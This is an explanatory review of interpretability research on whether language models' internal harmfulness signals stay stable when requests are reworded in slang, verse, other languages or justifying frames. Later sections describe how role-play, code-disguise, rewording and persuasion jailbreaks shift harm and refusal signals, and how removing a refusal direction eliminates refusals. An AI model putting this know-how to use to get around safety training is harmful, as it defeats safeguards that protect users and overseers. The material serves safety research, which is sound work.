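# Do harmfulness representations in language models become invariant to style with depth?

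## What a harmfulness representation is, and what invariance to style would mean

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire most of their abilities by learning to predict text. Developers then use safety training to teach them to refuse harmful requests. While a model processes a request, it computes long lists of numbers, which researchers can record. A harmfulness representation is a pattern in these numbers that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Finding one is fairly easy. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) recovered one from each of twelve small models, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. Establishing what the pattern responds to is harder. It may respond to the harm in a request or only to the wording people usually use for harmful requests, and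 the answer may change from one layer of the model to the next.

Suppose someone asks for a forged doctor's note to get a day off work. They could ask in plain English, in slang, in rhyming verse, in Swahili, or with a paragraph of reasons why the forgery is justified. A reader who knows both languages would recognize the same request in all five versions, even if they share few words. Invariance means that some quantity inside the model also stays the same when the wording changes.

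These rewordings, however, change different things. Style in the narrow sense is the choice of words and grammar, and slang changes only that. Verse changes the genre, or kind of text. Translation changes the language, and its effect depends a good deal on whether that language is high-resource, with plenty of text in the training data, like Spanish, or low-resource, like Swahili. A justification adds framing, which is context or argument that presents the request as legitimate. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) separates framing from surface changes in its test set, which includes 750 harmful requests inside a legitimising argument and 662 with surface changes such as slang, dialect and misspelling.

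The separation is sensible because it isn't obvious that a harm score should stay the same when the framing changes. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) treats the correct label as depending on the text, the intention behind it and the context of use. A request to analyse malware for an authorised investigation can share most of its vocabulary with a request to prepare malware for an attack, yet the two call for opposite decisions. The forged note might be a prop for a play, but a model sees only the text and cannot check. So a score that changes under slang, verse or translation is wrong, but before calling a change under framing an error, one has to decide whether the added words change what the user is asking for.

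### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. The number of tokens needed varies a lot by language. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) translated a set of English prompts and counted the tokens per original English word. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they found 1.07 in Mandarin and 8.19 in Telugu. Two versions of one request can therefore enter the model as quite different tokens, and the model has to compute any internal representation they share.

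A language model processes text in layers. It keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token, and every layer adds to this vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all previous layers. Attention heads, which are part of each layer, move information from one token's vector to another's. Researchers read the value of the residual stream at a given layer, which is called the activation. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the residual stream has 3,584 numbers and passes through 28 layers. In Aya-Expanse-8B, the other model that Balani and Panda tested, it has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Models of different sizes can be compared by relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the total number of layers.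 Layer 14 of the Qwen model and layer 16 of the Aya model both have a relative depth of 0.5.

Elhage and colleagues point out that in this design, information added by one layer persists unless another layer actively deletes it. Traces of slang or rhyme therefore don't disappear simply because the vector has passed through more layers. For a harm signal to become independent of wording, later layers have to cancel those traces, or the signal has to be in a part of the vector that the traces don't affect.

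Researchers also have to choose which token's vector to read. These models process text from left to right, so a token's vector can hold information only about that token and the ones before it. The last instruction token, at the end of the user's request, is the earliest position with access to the entire request. The chat template then adds a few fixed formatting tokens to mark where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. The model computes the first token of its reply from the last template token.

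Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared these two positions in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. As the title indicates, harm and refusal may be separate signals. In a forum post of the same name, they explain that they chose these positions because models refused harmful requests much less often without the template tokens after the instruction, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens.

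### A direction and a score

The commonest way to extract a harmfulness representation is to average. Take the activations of many harmful requests at one layer and one token position and call their mean m₁. Do the same for harmless requests and call the mean m₀. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the two, scaled to length one:

v = (m₁ − m₀) / ‖m₁ − m₀‖

The harmfulness score of a new request x, with activation h(x), is its projection on that direction:

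s(x) = h(x) · v

The dot product multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products, which reduces thousands of numbers to one. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) uses this construction on prompts in 23 languages. Other researchers train a probe, a small classifier that learns from activations to predict a label such as harmful or harmless, and use its output as the score. Balani and Panda trained theirs on 450 English prompts. Each activation contains far more numbers than there are prompts, so many different probes fit the data equally well, and only tests on new kinds of text can distinguish them.

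Subtracting one group's mean from the other's keeps every difference between them, including any unrelated to harm. Harmful examples often come from AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks. Llorente-Saguer noticed that the AdvBench prompts all end in a full stop while Alpaca instructions typically do not, so punctuation alone would nearly separate the sets. He therefore stripped the punctuation before measuring anything. Balani and Panda found that a classifier given only prompt length also told the two sources apart clearly better than chance.

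### Ranking and thresholds

Most papers judge a score by its AUROC, the chance that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it with a term for ties:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

where S⁺ is the score of a random harmful request and S⁻ that of a random harmless one. The formula contains no threshold. Anyone who wants to use the score as an alarm has to choose one, flag every request above it, and accept some rate of hits (harmful requests flagged) and some rate of false alarms (harmless requests flagged). AUROC averages over all possible pairs and says little about any particular cut-off.

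AUROC and the detection rate at a low false-alarm rate can differ widely. In Llorente-Saguer's comparison, a dedicated nine-billion-parameter safety classifier reached an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful requests at a 1% false-alarm rate. Two ways of fitting a direction differed by only 0.007 in average AUROC, but at the same false-alarm rate one caught about 80% of harmful requests and the other 71%.

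### Three grades of invariance

The claim that a harmfulness representation is invariant to style can mean several things. Ranking invariance, the weakest, means that harmful requests score above harmless ones within each style. Threshold invariance also requires that a single cut-off separates harmful from harmless requests in every style. Causal invariance means that adding the direction to the activation or removing it has the same effect on the reply in every style.

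A made-up example shows how the first two come apart. Four requests have these scores:

| | Plain prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4 | 0 |
| Harmless | 1 | −3 |

The harmful request scores higher than the harmless one by the same margin in prose and in verse, so AUROC within each style is 1.0. Pooling the styles gives four pairs of a harmful and a harmless request, and three are in the right order. The exception is the harmful poem, which scores 0, paired with the harmless prose request, which scores 1. Pooled AUROC is therefore 0.75. Suppose someone who has seen only prose sets the threshold at 2.5, halfway between the prose scores of 4 and 1. That threshold classifies every prose request correctly but misses every harmful poem, a failure that would not show in a paper that reported only the AUROC within each style.

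To see where the trouble comes from, split an activation into parts:

h = m + a + b + c + e

Here m is the average over all requests. The harm effect a takes one value for harmful requests and another for harmless ones, and the style effect b likewise differs between prose and verse. The interaction c covers whatever is peculiar to harm in a particular style, and e is noise, meaning everything specific to the single request. A dot product can be taken term by term, so the score splits in the same way:

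s = m·v + a·v + b·v + c·v + e·v

In the example, m·v is 0.5. Harmful content adds 1.5 and harmless content subtracts 1.5, while prose adds 2 and verse subtracts 2. The interaction and noise terms are zero.

If the same harmful request is written in prose and in verse, subtracting one score from the other cancels the terms in m and a. With no interaction and no noise, the result is the difference between the two style effects, projected on v. The two scores are therefore equal only if this difference has no component along v.

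A practical detector can work without exact invariance if the style shift is smaller than the gap between harmful and harmless, because some common threshold will still separate the four cases. In the example the shift is 4 and the gap is 3, so no threshold works. Lowering it to −1 catches the harmful poem but also flags the harmless prose. Real scores are noisy, so even a small shift changes the rates of hits and false alarms from style to style. Keeping those rates fixed requires a component of zero.

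This condition concerns one direction out of thousands. Poems can lie far from prose in the rest of the space without changing the score, so a harm signal can be invariant to style even when the representation as a whole contains a lot of information about style. If the harmful and harmless examples match in style and the interaction is small, v points along the harm effect. Threshold invariance then depends on whether the harm and style effects are orthogonal in the model, which the arithmetic does not guarantee.

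Ranking invariance is much easier to achieve. A harmful poem and a harmless poem share the same style effect, which cancels when they are compared, so their order stays the same unless noise or the interaction between harmfulness and style outweighs the difference between them. This may partly explain why high AUROCs within a language or genre are so common.

None of this establishes causal invariance, which depends on how later layers use the activation. To test for it, one intervenes on the activation h, either adding a multiple of the direction v to get h + λv or removing the direction to get h − (h·v)v, and then lets the model reply.

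Aziz and colleagues ran all three kinds of test on languages, using a direction from ten high-resource ones. In low-resource languages such as Swahili, harmful requests still tended to score higher than harmless ones, with AUROC above 0.85 in most cases. But scores were lower overall, as the poems' were in the example, and thresholds from the high-resource languages were often badly placed. Adding the direction restored many of the missing refusals, but required a larger λ. A request that starts lower needs a bigger push to reach the same point, so the larger λ alone does not show that the direction works differently in these languages. The requests that a model still answered after the push are better evidence of a causal difference. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the three models, they made up about two thirds of the remaining failures.

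### Invariance needs selectivity

A score that gave every request the same number would be perfectly invariant to style but useless for detecting harm. Its AUROC would be exactly 0.5, because every pair would be tied and ties count half. A useful score must also be selective, meaning that it differs between a harmful request and a harmless one with similar wording.

Vision research faced the same problem earlier. In *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks* (2009), Goodfellow, Le and colleagues tested whether units in deeper layers of an image network respond more steadily to shifted and rotated pictures. They divided the rate at which a unit fires on altered versions of the images that activate it most strongly by the rate at which it fires on random images. A unit that is always on scores 1, while one that fires on 1% of random images and on all the altered versions scores 100. By this measure,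 invariance grew modestly with depth in one type of network and substantially in another, so even in vision, depth alone did not guarantee a large increase. *On invariance and selectivity in representation learning* (2017) formally combines the two requirements in its title, so that two inputs should share a representation exactly when one is a transformation of the other. That would be too strict for a harm score, because two quite different harmful requests may have the same score, but a harmless request in the same style as a harmful one must not share its score.

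A test of selectivity is more demanding when its harmless requests resemble the harmful ones in topic or wording. Such requests are called hard negatives. Easy negatives are plainly different from the harmful requests, such as a request for a recipe compared with one about forgery. Balani and Panda trained probes on English and applied them to Swahili translations. The AUROC was 0.991 with easy negatives, but fell to 0.786 with hard negatives from a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound alarming. Their paper at one point describes the harmful half of that benchmark as safe requests, apparently by mistake. The higher score could be mistaken for evidence of invariance across languages, but a fair part of it seems to have come from how different the easy prompts looked.

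For verse the same reasoning means comparing harmful poems with harmless poems. Against harmless prose, a detector of rhyme would do splendidly.

Selectivity can also fail at a fixed threshold even when harmful requests usually score higher than legitimate ones. Schwarz built pairs of requests on the same topic and in a similar form, one harmful and one legitimate. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B, the harmful request scored higher than its partner in 58 of 70 pairs, but a threshold carried over from ordinary harmful prompts flagged 69 of the 70 legitimate requests. The sensitive topic raised scores here, whereas verse lowered them in the worked example, and both shifts make a fixed threshold unreliable.

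### A readable signal may go unused

Even if a score is invariant and selective, the model may not use it. An activation is a fixed function of the input, so, as Gao shows, it cannot contain any information about the label that the full input lacks. A successful probe shows that the information is easy to extract at that layer, but it may be there only because the input's words carry it.

A text baseline, which classifies prompts using only their words, gives some idea of how much the activations add. Mishra and colleagues tested several detectors on reworded requests across fifteen models, taking activations from the last instruction token. A baseline that weighs words and word pairs had an AUROC of 0.75. Latent Guard, an activation-based detector from Zhao and colleagues, had an AUROC of 0.65 with the same training examples. A linear probe reached 0.81, but classifiers using sentence embeddings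 from a separate model did about as well.

There is also direct evidence that a signal can be readable in a model that does not act on it. Llorente-Saguer included models from which others had removed the refusal mechanism, and the harm signal was as easy to detect in them as in the originals, to within 0.003 AUROC. Only interventions of the kind described above can connect a direction to behaviour, and this evidence is less complete than the evidence from probes. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compares four models. Its finding that refusal depends on a harm signal is supported by a causal test in OLMo but only by correlation in GPT-OSS, even though harmful and harmless requests lie far apart in GPT-OSS. Interventions can also be ambiguous. If adding a direction produces refusals, it may be a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction (one whose addition raises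 refusal and whose removal lowers it), and the two need not be the same.

Researchers interpret this evidence in three ways. Zhao and colleagues hold that models detect harm across a wide range of wordings but do not always act on it. A second view, with Schwarz's pairs among the main evidence for it, is that probes detect the topics and phrasing typical of harmful requests, and so become less reliable when harmless requests share them. A third view is that there is no single harmfulness direction to test for invariance. Llorente-Saguer, for example, changed which tokens the measurement covered and obtained directions about 73 degrees apart in the same layer of the same models.

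## Shared meaning across languages, and the step from language to style

The main reason to expect a harm signal that doesn't depend on style comes from research on translation. Several groups have found that when a model processes the same sentence in two languages, the activations start out different and become more alike towards the middle layers. If activations can converge despite a difference as obvious as language, perhaps they can also converge despite rhyme or slang. However, that research measured shared meaning in general, and applying its findings to harm and style requires several further assumptions.

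### The semantic hub

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a model places inputs with similar meanings near one another in a shared space, whether they are English, Chinese, code or images. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one brain region integrates information from separate areas, such as those for sight and hearing.

To test the idea on languages, they took 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations and recorded the activation at the last token in every layer. They compared these activations by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Unrelated sentences can also have similar activations, so at each layer they subtracted the average similarity of pairs with different meanings. Translations were still more similar than this baseline, most clearly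 in the middle layers. The result held for two English-dominant models, a Chinese-dominant one and BLOOM, which has no dominant language.

They also used the logit lens to examine the middle layers. A model predicts the next token by multiplying its final activation by an output matrix. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an earlier activation, which gives the token the model would predict if it stopped there. On Chinese text, Llama-3's early layers gave neither the next Chinese word nor its English translation a probability above chance. From about layer 17 to layer 31 of 32, the English word was clearly more probable. The pattern reversed in the Chinese-dominant model. BLOOM showed no clear intermediate language, so a shared space does not seem to require a dominant language.

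Similar activations could still be a by-product that later layers don't use. To test this, Wu and colleagues took the difference between Llama-3's activations for the English words "Good" and "Bad" and added it to the model's activations while it continued Spanish and Chinese texts. This shifted the sentiment of the continuations about as well as a difference computed from Spanish or Chinese words did, usually with little loss of fluency.

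Later work found limits to this. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a steering vector built from several languages improved Gemma-3 by 4.3 percentage points in Hausa. In an extreme low-resource case, the gain was a statistically insignificant 0.3 points. The paper's explanation is that the model's semantic features in that case are too weak to steer.

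### Moving a concept from one prompt to another

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching, which copies an activation from a model's run on one prompt (the source) into its run on another (the target). Their source prompt was for translating "book" from German to Italian, and their target prompt was for translating "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the last token's activation in Llama 2 7B, one layer at a time.

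When they copied at layers 0 to 11, the model still produced the Chinese word for lemon. At layers 12 to 16 it produced the Italian word for lemon, and after layer 16 it produced the Italian word for book. The output language therefore enters the last token's vector at layer 12 (a relative depth of 0.38) and the concept at about layer 16 (0.5). Dumas and colleagues note that parallel work on factual recall found the opposite order, so the order may depend on the task.

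This shows that language and concept can be separated, but the representation of the concept might still depend on the input language. The model could represent the German and Dutch words for "book" differently and translate each into Italian by a separate route. To check, they averaged the activations for "book" across prompts in several languages and inserted the mean at the position of the word to be translated. If each representation were tied to its language, the mean should be incoherent. Instead, the probability of the correct Chinese word went up. Averaging over different prompts in a single language pair did not increase it. The results were the same in several other models.

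*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment at 26 points during the training of EuroLLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and confirmed that shared concepts appear early. But native speakers checked the outputs and found that some of the improvement from patching was a change of word sense. For the French "avocat", which means both lawyer and avocado, the unpatched model wrote "avocado" and the patched model wrote "attorney", presumably because averaging keeps the sense that the languages have in common. Patching also helped less when the output language had less training data. The experiment covered only nouns, translated one word at a time.

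### A layer map for whole sentences

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, studied sentences instead of words. They found sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and patched the last token's activation from the good run into the bad one. As a control, they patched in the activation from a good run on an unrelated sentence. Any effect both patches share cannot come from the content of the original sentence.

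In Gemma-3 4B, when the good run was a translation into English, both patches switched the output to English at layer 16, equally well. One layer later, only the patch from the matching sentence improved the translation further. A reading-comprehension test with four answer options gave the same onset. Patching from the matching question raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while the unrelated patch stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing. The choice between closely related languages, such as Norwegian and Swedish, came much later. The order was the same in all three models (relative depth in brackets):

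| Model | Default to English | Content | Specific output language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | layer 16 (0.47) | layer 17 (0.50) | layer 24 (0.71) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | layer 18 (0.56) | layer 19 (0.59) | layer 28 (0.88) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | layer 13 (0.41) | layer 14 (0.44) | layer 24 (0.75) |

The content onsets agree well with the 0.5 that Dumas and colleagues found for single words. Qian and Scherrer also found early onsets for high-resource languages in Latin script, so the early arrival of Italian in the experiment by Dumas and colleagues need not conflict with the last column. The transitions in Llama were gradual, so its exact layer numbers deserve less weight. The patches changed only the last token's vector, so they show when content becomes available at that position, which may be later than when the model computes it. All three models were base models without safety training.

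### Shared features, and features for one language

Other work decomposes activations into components called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and they often have a recognisable meaning. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, though only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three of their simplified circuit diagrams. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in each language.

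The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present this circuit as one of the successes. A broader measurement supports the circuit. They compared paragraphs with their translations and measured what share of the features active in either version were active in both. This overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. The overlap was also higher than in a smaller model, especially for languages with different alphabets.

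Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on different mixtures of five languages and found the same rise and fall. It persisted when they left out English, with a peak at layers 5 and 6 of 12. A four-layer model did not show it.

Models also have features for particular languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) found 540 language-specific features among roughly two million in Llama 3.2 1B, mostly in the middle to late layers. Features common to at least nine of the 15 languages studied were concentrated in the early to middle layers. Activating the features specific to a language could push the output towards that language.

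### The argument by analogy

Applied to harm, the analogy runs as follows:

- In its middle layers, a model strips off the language of a request and keeps the meaning.
- Style is surface form, as language is, so the model strips it off as well.
- The harmfulness score is read from the meaning that remains.
- Therefore, from the middle layers on, the harmfulness score is independent of style.

The model usually has to reply in the language of the request, so it must retain information about that language. Harrasse and colleagues found that the late features which select the output language draw on information about the language from early layers. Even for language, then, the evidence fits a weaker claim than "strips off": the model builds a shared component of meaning and keeps the language elsewhere in the vector. That would be enough for a constant harmfulness score, provided the language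 part has no component along the harmfulness direction.

High similarity between translations does not establish this. Two activations of the same length L with cosine similarity c lie at a distance of

L√(2(1 − c))

from each other, and their harmfulness scores can differ by up to that amount. With c = 0.95, the maximum is about 0.32L. A harmful request and a harmless one in nearly the same words may well be closer together than that. Measurements of general similarity therefore leave room for a substantial shift in one particular score, and the lower harmfulness scores that Aziz and colleagues found in low-resource languages suggest that such shifts do occur.

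### Is style surface form, as language is?

The analogy has some direct support in the case of ordinary rewording. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied about 2,000 short English sentences and their paraphrases in DeepSeek-V3. They tested whether each sentence's nearest neighbours among the originals matched its paraphrase's nearest neighbours among the paraphrases. Agreement was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and it did not fall clearly until the last layer.

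They then averaged the activations of each English sentence's translations into six other languages, and removed the direction of that average from the activations of the English sentence and its paraphrase. This made the two much less similar, mainly in the central layers. So at least part of what English paraphrases have in common is also shared by translations.

Grammatical similarity, however, persisted in every layer. Sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings still had similar representations, and removing the meaning component barely changed this. Removing the grammatical component made paraphrases less similar to each other, but slightly improved the model's score on a test of finding the right paraphrase. Meaning seems to be only partly separable from form, and the test used plain sentences of at most ten words, which are very different from verse.

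Other kinds of style also persist. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), probes separated prompts worded in ways typical of men from those typical of women. Accuracy was 96% after the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B and stayed at least that high through layer 28, the last. The probes used an average over all tokens, which makes individual words easy to recover. *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a person's writing style becomes easier to detect with depth, but it compared people's own texts with a model's replies, so the probe may partly have learned to tell human writing from machine writing. Two of the "English" features that Andrylie and colleagues found, both in the last layer, responded to conversational and to formal writing, according to automatically generated descriptions.

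None of this refutes the analogy, since language persists too. A more serious problem is that translators try to keep the meaning fixed, while people often choose a style because of what they want to do. Linguists use the term "register" for the way language varies with the situation. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) explains that linguists regard the features of a register as functional because they suit the text's situation and purpose, which makes register evidence about who is writing and why.

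Genre can change what the user is asking for. A user who writes a poem about forging a doctor's note may want the forgery or only a second verse, and the model first has to work out which. With framing, a stated purpose may even justify a different score.

Training may also do less to separate meaning from style than from language. Körner and colleagues saw translation improve, particularly for lower-resource languages, in the phase when EuroLLM's training data included texts aligned across many languages, and they suspect this data was the cause. Examples of the same request in both prose and verse are probably much rarer. In ordinary text, style also tends to correlate with subject matter. *Style or Content?* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) used parallel translations of the Bible to control for this correlation, and found that style classifiers trained on texts with different content did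 worse once the content cues were gone. A language model trained on natural text could use the same correlation to infer content from style.

### Is harmfulness part of the shared meaning?

Most of the patching evidence concerns single words such as "book" and "lemon", whereas the harmfulness of a request depends on how its concepts relate. "How do I forge a doctor's note?" and "How do I spot a forged doctor's note?" contain nearly the same concepts, but only the first asks how to commit forgery. A model could represent forgery identically in every language and style and still classify the same request differently across them, if how it combines concepts depends on the wording.

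There is some evidence that shared representations also capture relations. Wu and colleagues compared English sentences with formal descriptions of who did what to whom. They then swapped two names in each description, so that it contained the same words but no longer fitted the sentence. In most of the models, the activation for the sentence was closer to the correct description than to the swapped one, though BLOOM did little better than chance.

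The correctness of an answer is a closer comparison because, like harmfulness, it is a judgement about a whole text. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained a probe on correct and incorrect answers in Qwen2-7B and tested it on reworded answers to new questions. The AUROC was 0.926, about 7% lower than without the rewording. But the rewording only added an opening such as "Simply put" to the answers. The result gives some support to the analogy for light changes of wording, but little evidence about verse or slang.

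Even if a model computes harmfulness from shared meaning, a researcher's harmfulness direction may also capture differences in style between the harmful and harmless examples, like the full stops in AdvBench. The score along that direction could then vary with style while the model's own representation of harmfulness stayed constant.

### What the analogy predicts for layers

If models process style as they process language, the harmfulness scores of a prose request and its verse version should differ most in the early layers. They should converge at a relative depth of roughly 0.4 to 0.6, where content is shared across languages in the translation experiments, and remain close through most of the later layers. They might diverge again near the end, as the model prepares a reply in a particular language and style. Convergence should also be stronger in larger models and weaker for rare styles,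 as it is for low-resource languages.

The depth at which representations converge should also depend on the token. Dumas and colleagues found that the concept is present at the word itself before it reaches the end of the prompt. Convergence could therefore appear earlier at the last instruction token than at the last template token, which must get the content from earlier positions.

These predictions concern differences between scores, but activation vectors in many models grow longer with depth, so the raw size of a difference can mislead. A better measure divides the shift between styles by the gap between harmful and harmless requests in the same style. In the earlier example with prose and verse, the shift was 4 and the gap was 3, a ratio of 1.33. The analogy predicts that this ratio falls towards zero in the middle layers. If the shift and the gap shrink in proportion, the ratio doesn't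 change and the representation has not become more invariant to style. According to *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026), how differences in wording separate from differences in meaning across layers is still relatively unexplored, even for ordinary paraphrases.

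## The view that models recognise harm in any wording but do not always act on it

A model may give a harmful answer to a reworded request even though its harmfulness score has not changed, because it fails to act on that score. Zhao and colleagues argue that this often happens. They hold that models' internal understanding of harmfulness is "more robust than their refusal decision" when requests vary. This claim is weaker than invariance, because it allows the harmfulness signal to weaken in an unusual style as long as refusal weakens more.

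Earlier work found that a single direction controls refusal, and researchers often used a request's projection on that direction to measure how harmful the request was. Zhao and colleagues tested whether models represent harm and refusal as one signal.

### Four groups of requests

On most data, models refuse the harmful requests and accept the harmless ones, so a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests separates refused from accepted ones equally well. Such data can't show whether models represent harm separately from refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the models' mistakes. They sorted plainly worded requests into four groups: harmful and refused, harmless and accepted, harmful but accepted, and harmless but refused. The first two groups, where the model behaved as intended, defined two clusters of activations. They then measured which cluster the activations for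 the mistakes were closer to at each layer.

| Mistake | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | refused harmful | accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | accepted harmless | refused harmful |

Activations at the last token of the user's request group by whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the template, just before the reply, group by whether the model is about to refuse or comply. Zhao and colleagues also examined neighbouring token positions in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. The last token of the request was the only position where, in all three models, harmful requests that the model accepted fell on the harmful side and harmless requests that it refused fell on the harmless side.

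Zhao and colleagues themselves raise the counterargument that the template token may also represent harmfulness, but that the model gets it wrong there. The model would then accept a harmful request because it had misjudged it, and the right-hand column would look the same. Clustering cannot rule this out, so they then intervened on the activations.

Three models are a small sample, but the split between the two positions also appears in others. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families. In *SafeDepth* (2026), 62 of 200 harmful prompts already had a positive danger score at layer 20 but still got a harmful answer.

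Mishra and colleagues ran a stricter test on fifteen models. A harmful request that one model accepts may look mild to every model, and in that case a score could follow refusals without carrying anything about the particular model's decision. So they took pairs of models, A and B, and kept only the requests that one refused and the other answered. On these requests they computed

Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

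where π(A) is the AUROC with which A's score predicts A's own refusals, and π(B) is the same for B. If both models gave each request the same score, Π would be exactly 0, because every request that A refused is one that B answered. The median was 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the last template token. For comparison, the probability that a model's reply opens with a refusal word gave 0.45.

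The signal at the instruction token is therefore largely independent of whether the model refuses, as the view requires. The view also requires the signal to represent harm, which this independence does not show, because a classifier given only the prompt's words would also get a Π of 0.

### The reply-inversion task

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last template token. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. In Llama 3.1 8B, Chua and colleagues found the two directions closely aligned around layer 12 of 32 and nearly at right angles in late layers. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, however, adding either direction to the activations of a harmless request made the model refuse, so refusals alone were not evidence that the harmfulness direction represented harm.

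The reply-inversion task gets around this by changing which word goes with harm. Normally a model that detects harm starts its reply with a word of refusal. Here the researchers put the request inside a question: could this user's prompt cause harm? The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Detecting harm now calls for a word of agreement, while "No" is the word that resembles a refusal. They then steered the model along each direction:

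| Request in the question | Intervention | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | none | No |
| Harmless | add harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Harmless | add refusal direction | No |
| Harmful | none | Certainly |
| Harmful | subtract harmfulness direction | No |
| Harmful | add refusal direction | No |

In the second row, which matters most, adding the harmfulness direction made the model answer that a harmless request, such as one for a cake recipe, could cause harm. Subtracting the direction had the opposite effect on harmful requests. If the direction merely promoted refusal words, adding it should have kept the answer at "No". The model therefore uses whatever this direction represents when it answers a question about harm.

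The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. Zhao and colleagues interpret the third row as showing that the model's judgement of the request did not change. But if the refusal direction pushes the model towards the word "No", the model would answer "No" whether or not its judgement had changed. The last row suggests that the direction does have this effect, because the model now answers that a harmful request could not cause harm. It would be strange for a refusal direction to make requests look safer, so it more likely affects the choice of word.

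In the steering results for ordinary requests, the refusal rate is the share of replies containing stock phrases such as "Sorry". In the reply-inversion results, it is the share of "No" answers. A reader of the researchers' forum post objected that a true refusal would be declining to answer the question, so a direction that produces "No" has arguably failed to produce a refusal. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name. They think the direction makes the model output the words it usually refuses with, and that the context determines which words those are. Without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", they would expect the model to sometimes decline and sometimes answer something like "No".

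An intervention that removes refusal avoids this bias towards "No". *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that removing the refusal direction in OLMo-3 lowered the refusal rate from 0.25 to zero but hardly changed a measure of moral judgement (0.73 against 0.75). This supports the claim that refusal can change while judgement stays the same, but the evidence comes from only one model, and moral judgement is broader than recognising whether a request is harmful.

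### Different directions for different harms

Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varies between risk categories, while the refusal direction is more consistent. Whether replies flip in the reply-inversion task might therefore depend on which harms, such as fraud or violence, were in the requests used to compute the harmfulness direction.

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, repeated the task by category in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They wrote pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with closely matched topics and sentence forms in 11 risk categories. From these they computed one general harmfulness direction and one for each category. They then subtracted from each category's direction its component along the general one, leaving only what was specific to that category.

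In some categories, the remainder alone made a model label harmless requests as harmful. The effect was largest for hate, harassment and violence and for adult content, and close to zero for several others. The order of the categories was similar across the three models, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97. The remainders that caused refusals varied more between models.

Qwen shows the difference between judgement and refusal most clearly. The remainder for hate, harassment and violence raised the rate of "Certainly" answers by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of harmless requests. The remainder for illegal activity raised "Certainly" answers by just 5.1 points, yet made the model refuse 7.1% of harmless requests. These results support the claim that harm and refusal are separate, but they also make it harder to speak of one harmfulness score. The differences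 between categories may still be small overall. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) fitted probes for 55 kinds of harm and found that their directions lie mostly in a space of few dimensions.

### When attacks succeed

Successful attacks test more directly whether models still recognise harm when the wording changes. Zhao and colleagues measured where attack prompts fell relative to the clusters from their four groups. They call this position the model's "belief", and they measured one belief for harmfulness at the instruction token and one for refusal at the template token. The attacks included persuasion, added strings of characters, and templates that contained the request. The refusal belief was low overall, on the side of accepted requests, but the harmfulness belief was still large for some kinds of attack.

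Chua and colleagues examined three kinds of attack in Llama 3.1 8B. Only the role-play attack had the effect Zhao and colleagues would expect, lowering the refusal signal and leaving the harmfulness signal high. An attack that disguised the request as code lowered both signals. An attack that reworded the request lowered the harmfulness signal while the refusal signal stayed active, and the model answered anyway.

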